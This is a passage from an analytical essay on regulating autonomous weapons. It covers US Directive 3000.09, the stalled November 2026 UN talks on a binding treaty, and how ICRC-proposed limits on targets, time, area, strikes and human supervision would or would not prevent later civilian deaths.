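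The United States leaves more to its commanders. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't prohibit weapons that target people. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area.

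Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that demanding predictability will prevent the worst outcomes. She argues that people planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. Her own case for autonomous weapons is that engineers can make them highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, as with ship defences that shoot down missiles. Her doubt about predictability is a fair warning about the ICRC's list, since a weapon can predictably destroy a town's water supply.

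### The talks of November 2026

In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric appealed for negotiations on a binding treaty. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". In the ICRC text of the appeal, he and Spoljaric warn that failing to act quickly will cost lives.

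Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The November conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to them. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

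Accounts differ on who was responsible. Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, says Russia led the opposition, while the American delegates were reluctant but looking for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

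According to Anews, the experts will recommend whether the instrument they develop over the next two years should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty is still possible. States could also negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They would not need Russia's consent, though the treaty would not bind Russia. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

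### What the limits do about later deaths

| Limit | How it can reduce later deaths | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Keeps the weapon from attacking power stations and bridges | A bomb aimed at a tank can break the pump beside it |
| Duration | Planners can rely on recent information about the area | The effects can outlast the mission by years |
| Area | Planners can map the pumps and power lines inside it | People outside the area may depend on them |
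| Number of strikes | Caps the damage from one mission | The next mission may start a new count |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Rules out a strike beside a pump | Harm through other routes, such as a longer war |
| Human supervision | Someone can stop the weapon | The supervisor also sees only the first effects |

In the convoy case, the ban on use near civilian objects protects the town most. A water pump is a civilian object, so the army could not use the autonomous aircraft there, and nobody would have to predict disease to apply the ban. The ban also restricts the army less than a general rule of pacifism would, because a human pilot could still attack the convoy, though the pilot might make the same mistake about the pump.

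A cap on strikes helps where damage accumulates. In the town with four pumping stations, a cap of two strikes per mission would leave two stations working, which is enough. Unlike a fixed budget of deaths, this cap doesn't require a casualty forecast for each strike. But it works only if somebody checks the stations between missions, because a second mission could destroy the remaining two, and then 800 people would die.

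A human supervisor has less control than it appears when a weapon acts within seconds. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human decisions cannot replace control during use, and that armies may need to run autonomous systems at human speed. Slower operation would give the supervisor time to look up what is beside the road, but the supervisor still would not know who will fall ill a year later.

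The ban on unpredictable weapons also affects how designers can learn from later deaths. The ICRC regards a weapon as likely to be unlawful if machine learning can change how it works after activation. People would therefore have to correct it between missions, which is probably safer because they could test the new rule first. But they would need to know what the old rule had done. None of the limits on the ICRC's list requires anyone to return to the site and count the dead, so an army could obey every limit in the table and still stop recording deaths after the first day. Conroy does call for research on the real consequences of harm to civilians, which could help fill this gap.
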